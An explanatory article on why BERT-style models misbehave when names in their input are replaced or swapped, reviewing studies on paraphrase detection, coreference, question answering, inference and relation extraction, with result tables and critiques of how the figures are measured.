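# Why changing named entities breaks BERT-style models, and what probing shows about their knowledge of syntax and of the world

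## What BERT-style models are and how their use of names is tested

BERT is a neural network that turns text into vectors, long lists of numbers that another program can use to label the text, compare it with another text or find an answer in it. Researchers at Google released BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, in 2018. An encoder of this kind takes in a whole passage at once, and the words on both sides of a given word shape that word's vector. Unlike the systems behind chatbots, it does not write text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, still describe BERT as the most widely used version of the design. Its relatives include RoBERTa (trained longer on more text), SpanBERT (trained on runs of hidden words) and LUKE (which has separate vectors for people, places and other entities).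 "BERT-style model" here covers all of them.

After these models set records on language benchmarks, researchers noticed that they handle names oddly. Replacing one company's name with another throughout a pair of sentences may change how the model classifies the pair, even though nothing relevant has changed. The model may also keep the same classification when it should change, such as when the two people in a sentence are swapped so that the lender becomes the borrower.

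### From text to vectors

BERT first splits its input into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Each common word has its own entry, but BERT splits a word without one into smaller pieces, as it does with many rare names. *What's in a Name?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tobey, which becomes *To*, also an English preposition, and *##bey*. The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

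Each token then gets a starting vector, which is 768 numbers long in the smaller model, BERT-base. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the sentence it belongs to, since the input may contain two. The position vector is important for names. "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle" contain the same words, so the model can distinguish them only by the positions of those words.

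A stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large, then reworks these vectors. The main operation in a layer is attention. For every token it computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It compares the query of token i with the key of each token j, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to blend the values:

new vector for token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

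Here d is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns scores into weights. The vector for "lent" can thus take in information about who comes before the verb and who comes after it. Each layer of BERT-base runs twelve of these computations in parallel, merges the results and passes them through another small network. It also adds its input to its output, so information about the original token can be preserved through the layers. The last layer outputs one vector per token, and each vector depends on the entire input.

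### Two stages of training

The first stage, pre-training, uses no hand-labelled data. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random and trained the network to predict them from the rest of the text. A mask symbol replaced 80% of the chosen pieces, a random piece replaced 10%, and the other 10% stayed the same. The mask symbol never appears in later use, so they didn't mask every chosen piece, to keep the network from depending on it. BERT also learned to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

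The procedure treated the pieces of a split word separately, so it could hide *##bey* and leave *To* visible. What helps the model predict a hidden word also depends on the sentence. Almost any name fits in "___ lent Peyton a bicycle", but in an encyclopedia's sentence about a novel's author, the model predicts better if its weights store who wrote the novel. Pre-training therefore leaves a model with some world knowledge, meaning facts that are in its weights and not in the input.

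The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to one task with labelled examples. Every input begins with a special token called CLS (for "classification"), whose final vector C summarises the input. Fine-tuning adds a classifier, a matrix W with one row per label, which gives the label probabilities as softmax(CWᵀ). For a task with three labels, W adds only 2,304 parameters to the 110 million already in BERT-base. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them, and Devlin and colleagues report that it took at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU. The labelled sets in their main benchmark, GLUE, ran from about 2,500 examples to about 390,000. If a fine-tuned model handles names badly, the cause could therefore be the billions of words of general text used in the first stage or the much smaller labelled set used in the second.

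### The tasks and how researchers score them

Relation extraction is the task of identifying the relation that a text states between two given entities, for instance that a person works for a company. The label comes from a fixed list, which normally includes "no relation". *Matching the Blanks* (Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019) inserted special marker tokens before and after each of the two names and gave the classifier the final vectors of the two opening markers, joined end to end, instead of the CLS vector. On development data from TACRED, a standard relation benchmark, BERT-large had an F1 score of 23.4 with the CLS vector and no markers, and 70.1 with markers and their vectors. Without markers, the input doesn't show which two entities are meant when a sentence mentions three or more. With the marker vectors, the classifier also works from the vectors of tokens right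 next to the names.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences and must classify whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Paraphrase detection also uses two sentences, but the label is only whether they mean the same thing. The two tasks are easy to confuse in this literature because Balasubramanian and colleagues list their experiment on paraphrase pairs under "NLI".

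Coreference resolution means finding all the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. In "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle and wanted it back", "a bicycle" and "it" belong in one group. The output for a document is a set of such groups.

In extractive question answering, the model gets a question and a passage and must pick out the stretch that answers the question. Fine-tuning adds one vector for the start of an answer and one for its end, and the model selects the stretch whose first and last tokens best match these vectors. The best-known dataset is SQuAD, with about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages. Its second version adds more than 43,000 questions that the passage does not answer, for which the correct output is "no answer".

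Accuracy is the share of examples with the right answer. It misleads where one label dominates: if nine pairs of names in ten have no relation, a program that always outputs "no relation" is 90% accurate and useless. F1 avoids this by combining precision, the share of the reported relations that are correct, with recall, the share of the true relations that the system reported:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

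Suppose a text states 80 relations and a system reports 50, of which 40 are right. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62, or 62 on the 100-point scale that most papers use. In question answering, the same formula measures how many words the predicted answer shares with the correct one.

### Three ways to change a name

"Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" and "Peyton borrowed a bicycle from Kendall" are paraphrases. A tester can do three things to the names.

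| Change | First sentence | Second sentence | Paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle | Peyton borrowed a bicycle from Kendall | Yes |
| Consistent replacement | Morgan lent Peyton a bicycle | Peyton borrowed a bicycle from Morgan | Yes |
| One-sided change | Morgan lent Peyton a bicycle | Peyton borrowed a bicycle from Kendall | No |
| Role swap | Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle | Peyton borrowed a bicycle from Kendall | No |

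Consistent replacement changes every occurrence of a name to another name of the same type. Balasubramanian and colleagues automated this with a program that tried up to 50 substitute names on each example and kept the versions on which the model did best and worst. They also measured stability, the share of examples whose prediction stayed the same through all the substitutions. This measure is strict, since a single name that changes the prediction makes an example unstable. In documents with pronouns, they replaced male names with male names and female names with female names, and changed every occurrence of a first or last name, so that the correct grouping of names and pronouns stayed the same.

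A tester who changes only one text in a pair needs no new labels, just an expectation of whether and how the answer should change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this into a general method called CheckList, with "invariance" tests, where the prediction should stay the same, and "directional" tests, where it should shift. In one example, two duplicate questions are about India's opinion of Donald Trump. If John Green replaces Trump in only one of them, they are no longer duplicates.

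Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on question answering in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. They left the passage unchanged and edited the question, for example by changing "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" to ask about monks in Las Vegas. They counted a failure only when the model gave its old answer with a higher probability than before, which makes the count conservative. An edited question can by chance still have the old answer, but they checked a sample by hand and found that this was uncommon for changed names.

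A role swap exchanges two names within a sentence. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is a large dataset built around such swaps, though it also contains swapped adjectives and other reorderings. A program labelled the words of a real sentence by type and refilled each slot with words of the same type from that sentence, so "flights from New York to Florida" became "flights from Florida to New York". Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The human check is necessary because some swaps don't change the meaning, as when "Nicole is related to Heather" becomes "Heather is related to Nicole". Ribeiro and colleagues therefore wrote separate tests for symmetric relations like this and for relations like hurting, where the order of the names determines who did what to whom.

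### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

Welbl and colleagues define oversensitivity as a prediction changing when an edit preserves the meaning, and undersensitivity as a prediction staying the same when the meaning changes. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) had already examined both problems in pre-BERT dialogue systems, using tests called "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". For names, consistent replacement exposes oversensitivity, while one-sided changes and role swaps expose undersensitivity.

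Errors under consistent name replacement and errors on role swaps need not have a single cause. Consistent replacement would not affect a program that outputs "paraphrase" whenever two sentences share nearly all their words, because the overlap stays the same, but the program would get every meaning-changing role swap wrong. A program that outputs "not a paraphrase" whenever a certain bank appears would fail under consistent replacement when that bank enters or leaves the text, and this fault has nothing to do with word order. A real model could have both defects, in different proportions for different tasks.

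A stable prediction alone is therefore weak evidence of understanding. One of the dialogue systems that Niu and Bansal tested was robust to their changes in wording because it used only the entities in the input.

A drop in score can also mislead. *MERGE* (2025), a test for natural language inference, makes only minimal word replacements because heavier rewriting can disturb familiar shortcuts such as word overlap, and the lower score then need not reflect a failure of reasoning.

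### The competing explanations

These tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. To study what happens inside the model, researchers use a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as a classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors.

There are four possible explanations for why BERT-style models have trouble with names. The simplest is that some names occur mostly with one label in the fine-tuning data, so the model learns to predict the label from the name. The second is that the model learns such associations in pre-training. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, mentions that BERT predicts that a person with an Italian-sounding name is Italian even when that is false. The third, which the same survey suggests, is that BERT may never form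 a generic idea of a named entity, in which case a model could handle Facebook well and Novell badly because it doesn't represent what the two have in common. The fourth is that the model's vectors may contain the structure of the sentence, including who lent and who borrowed, but the model makes little use of it in its predictions.

The explanations differ on two points. The first is whether the sentence structure that a probe can find in the vectors affects the output. Rogers and colleagues lean towards the view that BERT often does not need its syntactic knowledge to solve its tasks, while others, encouraged by the prominence of that knowledge in the middle layers, think the model uses it. The second is whether the fault lies in the task data or in the pre-trained model. If skewed labels are to blame, better-balanced examples should fix most of the problem, but if pre-training left the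 model without a usable representation of names, the problem will be much harder to fix with new labels.

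## What happens when names are replaced or swapped

An explanation of these failures has to account for their size and pattern. Both are easy to misread because the best-known figures come from deliberate searches for bad cases or from test sets whose mix of labels distorts the score.

### Searching for the worst name

*What's in a Name?* makes 50 versions of each test example by substituting names drawn at random from a list of one type, such as organisations. It scores the model's output on each version against the correct answer, which is the same for all 50. The lowest-scoring version goes into a "worst" test set and the highest-scoring one into a "best" set. Stability is the share of examples whose prediction never changed.

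Balasubramanian and colleagues ran this experiment on paraphrase detection, coreference resolution and grammar correction. In grammar correction, a model corrects sentences from students' essays and is scored with F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. They also made ten copies of most test sets with names chosen at random, without searching for extremes.

| Task and type of name | Test examples | Original names | Random names (mean) | Worst | Best | Stability |
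|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection, organisations | 218 pairs | 84.8 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 86.8% |
| Grammar correction, people | 328 sentences | 50.9 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75% |
| Grammar correction, countries | 82 sentences | 47.9 | not reported | 32.1 | 51.5 | 63.4% |
| Coreference resolution, people | 210 documents | 76.5 | 76.4 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 12.9% |

In paraphrase detection, the whole gap between 79.9 and 90.0 comes from the roughly 29 of 218 pairs whose predicted label changed at least once. The substitutes were Fortune 500 companies, so obscure names do not explain the changes. One pair describes an executive who sits on a company's management committee. The model correctly labelled it a paraphrase when the company was Facebook, but not when it was Microsoft.

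In grammar correction, the errors can appear some distance from the name. One student wrote about countries, "such as Greece or Bulgaria", whose economy "relies merely on tourism". When Oman and Venezuela replaced those names, the model changed the correct "relies", five tokens later, to "rely". A grammar corrector of a different design was also sensitive to names. It scored 42.3 with the original names and between 36.7 and 45.2 with replacements, a range less than half as wide as BERT's.

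Nobody would see the worst and best scores in ordinary use. The worst set gives each example the name that hurts it most, and picking extremes out of 50 tries would open a gap even if names only added a little random noise. The random names are a better guide to ordinary use, and they barely change the scores. Coreference goes from 76.5 to 76.4, with a standard deviation of about one point between the ten copies, so a new name helps about as much as it hurts. The lists of people also left out names from the training data, so unfamiliarity alone seems to do these models little harm.

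Starting from about 5,000 first names, Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for names that consistently hurt grammar correction across sentences, and found none. The ten worst candidates lowered the score by 1 to 1.5 points on the data used for the search, but by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on other sentences. In this task, the harm seems to come from particular combinations of a name and a sentence, not from the name alone.

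### What "85% of predictions change" means

People quote the coreference result most, usually as Balasubramanian and colleagues state it in their introduction, that changing a single name alters the prediction for 85% of test sentences. These "sentences" are whole documents, each with many coreference groups. Of the 210 documents, 27 (the 12.9% in the table) kept exactly the same groups through all 50 replacements. In each of the other 183, at least one of the 50 names changed at least one group.

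This is not the chance that one random replacement changes the output. Suppose that each replacement changes a document's output with probability p, independently of the others. Then the share of documents that survive B replacements is

stability = (1 − p)^B

If each replacement has a 4% chance (p) of changing the model's output, testing B = 50 replacements per document gives a stability of only 13%. Testing 10 would give 66%. The 4% is an illustration, not an estimate, because real documents differ from one another. The stability score would be the same whether each of the 183 unstable documents changed under just one of its 50 names or under all of them. However, a random replacement would change the output for a random document less than 2% of the time in the first case and 87% of the time in the second.

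The figure does show that in most documents at least one replacement name harms the output, and the damage can be serious. In a transcript that mentions "Chris Hill our ambassador", the model correctly linked the ambassador to a later "he". When his name was changed to Sam Rusnock, the model also added "Speaker Gingrich", a different man, to the group. In another transcript, when Arianna Huffington was renamed Sydnie Rabaut, the model failed to find her group at all. On average the output differed by two groups, and in one document a single replacement affected almost 17. The F1 scores in the table count only the groups that contain the replaced name, since the many unaffected groups in a long document would otherwise hide the effect.

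### Why question answering looked safe

On SQuAD, the same researchers took questions that mention a person and renamed that person in both the question and the passage. BERT's F1 fell from 82.0 to 81.9, and they described the model as completely robust. They tried only 10 names per question here, which made them less likely to find a name that causes errors, but a drop of 0.1 is still tiny.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, tested four more datasets alongside SQuAD. They renamed the answer rather than a person in the question. A program found answers that were people, organisations or places, chose a substitute of the same kind, and replaced the old name everywhere, including in the answer key. The substitutes came from other answers in the same test set, databases of real names, or random strings of letters. For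 each source, they averaged the results of five rounds of renaming instead of looking for the worst case, so the drops in score show the effect of a typical new name. They measured exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model picks out exactly the right stretch of text.

| Dataset | Source of the answers' positions | Original | Names from the same test set | Database names | Random strings |
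|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Human annotators | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | Human annotators | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | Human annotators | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | Distant supervision | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | Distant supervision | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

The two studies found similar results on SQuAD. When Yan and colleagues replaced only the names of people with names from a database, the score fell from 82.8 to 81.7. On TriviaQA, the same kind of change lowers BERT's score by 23 points, so SQuAD shouldn't be taken as typical of question answering.

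Distant supervision produces training data with little effort. The makers of a dataset start with a question and its known answer, collect web pages, and assume that any passage containing the answer supports it. But a passage often mentions the answer, such as the novelist Jack Higgins, without giving any of the facts in the question. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn to read from such examples, so it learns to pick Jack Higgins whenever the question asks for an author and his name is in the passage. The errors fit this account. When names were replaced with ones from a database, the share of SearchQA errors in which the model's choice had no word in common with the answer rose from 46% to 67%, so the model was mostly failing to find the right entity, not misjudging where its name begins and ends.

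The test questions came from the same sources as the training questions, so some test passages will also lack the evidence needed to answer. Answering these questions requires prior knowledge about a name such as Jack Higgins, and once the name is replaced, no reader could answer them. Some of the 23 points therefore reflect questions that became unanswerable, but the published scores don't show how many.

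Faulty substitutions, which would be a less worrying explanation for the losses, seem too rare to account for them. Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA examples of each type by hand, and at most three of the 30 with place names had an error in either of the two steps they examined. Yet renaming did the most harm to places. With names from a database, BERT's TriviaQA score fell by 36.3 points when the answer was a place, compared with 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. Places were also the worst affected on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. A likely reason is that the TriviaQA training set contains only about 12,000 different place names, compared with 54,000 names of people and 40,000 of organisations.

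The origin of a person's name also affected performance. On TriviaQA, BERT scored 54.6 with American names, 56.1 with French names, 48.8 with Arabic names and 44.8 with Chinese names, all written in the Latin alphabet. In a sample of 1,500 American first names, neither a name's popularity nor how clearly it was male or female seemed to matter.

Unfamiliar names explain only part of the drop. Swapping in names from the same test set, which are no less familiar to the model than the originals, still accounts for 14 of the 23 points lost on TriviaQA. These swaps break the link between the answer and whatever the model has stored about it.

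Renaming also lowers the scores of much larger and newer models that generate text. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models see through mock politeness, and includes 508 multiple-choice questions on 170 scenes. The paper renames the characters throughout but keeps their ranks, relationships and dialogue. Three large current models and a smaller base model lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points, averaged over two sets of new names, while a model trained specifically for the task kept its score. The models had to answer without a reasoning stage, so the loss may be smaller in normal use.

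### Pairs where the answer should change

All of these tests keep the correct answer fixed. *Understanding Roles and Entities* (Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral, 2019) introduces natural language inference pairs in which changing the names should change the correct answer.

Their first dataset, NER-CHANGED, is named after named entity recognition, the task of finding names in text. Part of it comes from bAbI, a collection of very simple stories. "Mary moved to the hallway" became the template "personX moved to the hallway", and names from a list of 15 gender-neutral ones replaced "personX". There are 398 such templates with a single name. If the first sentence is "Kendall moved to the hallway" and the second is "Peyton moved to the hallway", the correct label is "neutral", because the first neither implies nor contradicts the second. Another 945 templates came from longer news sentences, with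 pairs in which Dublin or Shanghai "defied international pressure". Some pairs change a number or a date instead of a name.

They built the second dataset, ROLE-SWITCHED, using VerbNet, a dictionary that records what sort of participant each verb can take. They chose verbs such as "lend", where a person can fill either of two roles, and swapped the names, so that "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" became "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle". These pairs are again labelled "neutral". Other pairs swap ordinary nouns in longer sentences, producing sentences such as "Propellers have been used to drive many kinds of power plant." In both datasets, the pairs labelled "entailment" are the same sentence twice.

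Mitra and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on SNLI, a standard collection of 570,000 sentence pairs built on image captions. The model scored 8.37% on NER-CHANGED and 20.81% on ROLE-SWITCHED. Adding about 85,700 training examples with changed names raised the first score to 80.55%, and adding about 10,400 with swapped roles raised the second to 72.15%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs was about 89% after either addition.

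The low scores alone don't prove that BERT treats all names as interchangeable, because accuracy depends on the mix of labels, which Mitra and colleagues don't report. A program that always answered "entailment" would have an accuracy equal to the share of pairs that repeat the same sentence. If about a fifth of the role-swap pairs did so, the program would roughly match BERT's 20.81%.

Another result in the same experiment makes this doubtful. ESIM, an older and much smaller network, scored 53.96% on the same role swaps, although it labelled the bicycle swap "entailment" with 96% confidence. If it labelled most swaps that way, more than half of the pairs must have been repeated sentences. BERT's score would then mean that it often failed to label a sentence as entailing itself. That is hard to believe of a model that gets about nine in ten SNLI pairs right, so a fault in the experiment would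 be a better explanation.

The label "neutral" is also debatable. SNLI's annotators assumed that both sentences describe the same scene, which makes "contradiction" the natural label for many pairs that could logically both be true. A model that detected the swap and answered "contradiction" would have scored zero for that answer.

Shrivastava (2019), one of the three, changed that label to "contradiction" in a master's thesis, *Understanding the Importance of Entities and Roles in Natural Language Inference*, and enlarged the datasets to roughly 340,000 and 146,000 pairs. The results for BERT-large were quite different.

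| Test set | Training data | Mitra and colleagues | Shrivastava |
|---|---|---|---|
| NER-CHANGED | SNLI only | 8.37% | 55.56% |
| NER-CHANGED | SNLI and matching examples | 80.55% | 69.31% |
| ROLE-SWITCHED | SNLI only | 20.81% | 49.74% |
| ROLE-SWITCHED | SNLI and matching examples | 72.15% | 49.78% |

After training on SNLI alone, four of the five models in the thesis scored within half a percentage point of 50% on role swaps. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 50% if half of the pairs repeat the same sentence. BERT therefore still fails on role swaps, but it scores at chance level rather than far below it.

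The benefit of retraining is less consistent. When Shrivastava added about 129,000 role-swap examples to the training data, BERT's score on new ones didn't change. Its accuracy on the training data was 82.33%. A model that kept its earlier accuracy on SNLI and guessed on every role swap would get about 81%, so BERT seems to have learned almost nothing even from the role swaps it trained on. ESIM reached 93.72% with the same data. When MNLI, which has more varied texts, replaced SNLI, ESIM also got stuck, at 50.51%. Such erratic results suggest a problem with the training more than a limit on what BERT can represent.

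Dates and numbers make up about 59% of the pairs in the enlarged NER-CHANGED, so the scores of 55.56% and 69.31% don't really measure performance on changed names.

Neither dataset is a good test of understanding, because every "entailment" pair consists of two identical sentences and every other pair contains a difference. A program that compared the sentences letter by letter would get every role-swap pair right without any notion of lending or borrowing. BERT's failure on such an easy test before it had seen matching examples is striking, but a high score afterwards would be weak evidence that it understood roles.

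### Swaps that a letter-by-letter comparison cannot solve

PAWS, the dataset of reordered sentences, prevents this shortcut. Its paraphrases, like its non-paraphrases, differ in word order or wording, and its test data contains no pairs of identical sentences. Many of its pairs involve names. For example, swapping the names in "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched" changes who gets punched.

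Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT-base on Quora Question Pairs, a set of about 400,000 question pairs. Only about 1,000 of these pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. In this training set, it is therefore usually correct to assume that two questions with the same words have the same meaning. BERT got 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs right, but only 33.5% of the 677 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) separately measured 91.3% and 32.2%.

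According to the published labels, paraphrases make up 31.3% of the pairs in the Quora part of PAWS. A program that called every pair a paraphrase would therefore score about 31%, very close to BERT's score. Labeling every pair as not a paraphrase would score about 69%.

Zhang and colleagues then added 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose 51 points to 85.0%, and its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at 90.5%. The rise overstates what BERT learned about word order, since answering "not a paraphrase" for every reordered pair would have brought its PAWS accuracy to about 69%.

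A second measure shows real learning as well. The area under the precision–recall curve depends on how well a model ranks true paraphrases above the other pairs, regardless of the threshold used to separate them. Random ranking would score about 31 here, roughly the percentage of pairs that are paraphrases. BERT could barely tell the two kinds of reordered pair apart before the extra training, scoring 35.1, but did so quite well afterwards, scoring 83.1. Training on about 6,000 pairs was enough to reach 74, and the score was still rising at 12,000.

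Wikipedia sentences supplied a larger part of PAWS, with 44.2% paraphrases. BERT reached 90.4% accuracy on this part after training on about 49,000 pairs. Word swaps in Wikipedia sentences produced non-paraphrases 88% of the time, so Zhang and colleagues obtained most of their paraphrases by having a program translate sentences into German and back. Because translation tends to change a few words and swapping does not, a model could have used changes in vocabulary to guess the labels. To guard against this, they also paired swapped sentences with translated ones. A simple model that disregards most word order scored 55.8%, the same as it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase", so vocabulary alone can't have helped much.

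The design of the model matters too. After training with the Quora part of PAWS, the same simple model still scored 30.0%, and a network that reads sentences in both directions but doesn't compare their words with each other scored 57.6%. Malon, Kadav and a co-author had found something similar in 2018, before BERT. The entailment models of the time missed changes of meaning that came from grammar and word order, and retraining fixed this in some models but not all. BERT can learn the distinction, so its failure on PAWS after ordinary training cannot be because it is unable to take in word order.

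Some of the insensitivity exists before fine-tuning. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared BERT's vectors for 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with its vectors for two variants of each. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar but changes the meaning. People considered who saved whom when they judged similarity, but the vectors of BERT and three text-generating models mainly reflected the grammar. The BERT comparison used the vector of the CLS token, which is trained very little to summarise a sentence before fine-tuning, but the average over all tokens and the vector of the verb gave much the same result. Some of the models' attention heads did track the roles reliably, but this information had little influence on the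 sentence vector. These sentences contain no names, so the difficulty with roles is not limited to names.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) swapped names in a fine-tuned model's test data so that the name and the description pointed to different answers. The model was right 86.4% of the time when each name appeared with its usual description. After the swap, it followed the name in 58.8% of cases and the description, which was correct, in only 33.1%. A version trained with randomised names followed the description in 82.0% of cases and the name in 10.9%. With the original names, the two versions scored almost the same (86.4% and 87.5%), so a standard test would hardly have distinguished them.

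## The view that models learn which names go with which labels

The simplest explanation for these failures is that models learn which names go with which labels during fine-tuning. If a name occurs with only one label in the fine-tuning data, a model can label those examples correctly from the name alone.

Shortcuts like this are cheap to learn. Each training example raises the score of the correct label and lowers the scores of the others. With the standard loss function, the push on the score of label r is proportional to

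yᵣ − pᵣ

where yᵣ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, and pᵣ is the probability that the model currently gives to r. If a name always comes with the same label, every example that contains it pushes in the same direction until the model is nearly certain. The wording of a relation varies much more, so the same number of examples teaches the model less about any one phrase.

Most tests of this explanation use relation extraction, usually on TACRED. TACRED has 106,264 examples, of which 79.5% are labeled "no relation" and the rest with one of 41 relations.

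### What a model can do with the names alone

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, trained and tested BERT on five versions of the TACRED inputs.

| Input | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Context and names | SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | 68.3 |
| Context and types | ORGANISATION was founded by PERSON | 68.6 |
| Context only | SUBJECT was founded by OBJECT | 57.0 |
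| Names only | SpaceX, Elon Musk | 46.6 |
| Types only | ORGANISATION, PERSON | 27.7 |

BERT gets about two-thirds of its full score from the two names alone, without a sentence that states the relation. Entity types explain part of this, since an organisation and a person allow only some of the 41 relations. The other 19 points come from the particular names, so the shortcut is present in the data. However, the names-only model was given no sentences, so its score doesn't measure how much a model relies on names when it also has the sentence.

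The first two rows are evidence against this view. With the context available, BERT did just as well with only the entity types as with the names. Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information in names is type information. They also compared individual predictions. The model with types repeated 95.7% of the correct predictions of the model with names, and 68.1% of its wrong ones. The first percentage isn't very impressive if it includes the "no relation" examples, which any two decent models will mostly get right. The second means that about a third of the errors made with names disappeared or changed without them.

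Equal scores can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. When a sentence said a woman "was born in Washington state", the model with names answered "state of residence", the only relation Washington had in the training data. When another said Bank of America had acquired Countrywide Financial, the model answered "no relation", the only label "Bank of America Corp." had in training. The shortcut explanation predicts both errors. But the model with types missed that "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" were the same boy, which is hard to see when both names have been replaced with PERSON.

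Removing the types as well costs more than 11 points. To find out why, Peng and colleagues took a tenth of the errors that only the context-only model made, discarded mislabelled examples and sorted the rest by hand:

- In 42%, the text had a clear pattern that the model missed, as with a "Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament".
- In 31%, even a person could hardly tell the relation without the names. One such sentence mentions the leader of a Baptist group, and the correct label is her religion.
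- In 27%, the sentence became ambiguous, for instance because the hidden place could be a country or a state.

Peng and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that the model with full input may rely on shallow clues from the names when it doesn't understand the context. That is possible, but adding the types alone fully restored the score in their own results, so the context-only model may only have lacked the information that the entities were a person and an organisation.

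Their experiments with less training data are better evidence for the shortcut.

| Share of TACRED training data | Context and names | Context only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.1 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| 10% | 57.9 | 44.6 | 43.3 |
| 100% | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |

With 1% of the data, names were more useful than context, and adding context to them didn't help. With 10%, the names-only model had reached 93% of its final score, while the context-only model was still 12 points below its own. This is what one would expect if models learn links between names and labels quickly and the language that expresses relations slowly. The pattern didn't hold on SemEval, a dataset that marks nominals of all kinds, not just proper names. There, context was more useful than the marked words even with 1% of the data (29.4 against 24.5).

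Wiki80 has the same problem as TACRED. BERT picked the right one of its 80 relations 78.1% of the time from the names alone, compared with 91.3% from the full input.

### Renaming people and organisations in TACRED

If a model uses these links even when it has the sentence, new names should make it less accurate. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, first counted the names in TACRED's test set. Its 15,509 examples have only 420 different names as subjects, and one company, ShopperTrak, is the subject of 270 examples. They then gave LUKE only the names and counted an example as having a shortcut if LUKE still gave the correct label. By this measure, more than 70% of the examples have shortcuts.

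That percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the count includes the "no relation" examples, a program that always answers "no relation" would find "shortcuts" in roughly 80% of the data without looking at the names.

An earlier measurement avoids the problem. *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) looked only at examples for which a model called IRE had predicted a person's job title, employer or origin. IRE is a version of RoBERTa that Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, fine-tuned with each name's type written next to it. With the context removed, IRE still predicted the same relation more than half of the time. The types may account for some of this, since few relations are possible between a person and a job title.

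To build a benchmark called ENTRED, Wang, Hooi and colleagues removed examples with wrongly annotated names, which left 12,419. They replaced only the names of people and organisations, because swapping other things often breaks the sentence. They drew the new names at random from a list of 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations, mostly from Wikipedia, and always replaced a name with one of the same type.

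| Version of the model | LUKE, TACRED | LUKE, ENTRED | IRE, TACRED | IRE, ENTRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.7 | 45.0 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| Rare labels repeated in training | 73.1 | 45.8 | 73.9 | 49.6 |
| More weight on hard examples | 72.9 | 47.1 | 74.1 | 49.5 |
| Neither names nor types | 21.3 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Types without names | 44.9 | 45.9 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Names and types | 72.3 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
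| CoRE correction | 74.6 | 61.7 | 74.7 | 64.2 |

LUKE loses 38% of its score and IRE 34%. (The published table puts LUKE's loss at 44%, but a fall from 72.7 to 45.0 is 38%.) Scores barely change for models that don't receive the names as input, so the new names cause the losses.

The ENTRED benchmark measures something close to a worst case because of how it picks names. The program replaces the names in each example up to 200 times, stopping as soon as the model gets the example wrong. The "worst" test sets in *What's in a Name?* are similar, but ENTRED makes four times as many attempts. Even if each replacement had only a 0.25% chance of causing an error, 200 rounds would overturn 39% of the correct answers.

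In one published example, a Zambian official signs a loan agreement with a lender, and the correct label for the marked pair is "no relation". The search replaces the two names with "American Association of University Women" and "Willingboro Chapter", and LUKE then predicts "members". That label is wrong for this sentence, but the names do belong to an association and one of its chapters.

In two other examples, the original pair is a parent and child with the same surname, and the new names have nothing in common. The model should still be able to identify the relation, because the text contains "mother" or "son of". But a shared surname is also good evidence of a family relation, and the replacement removes it.

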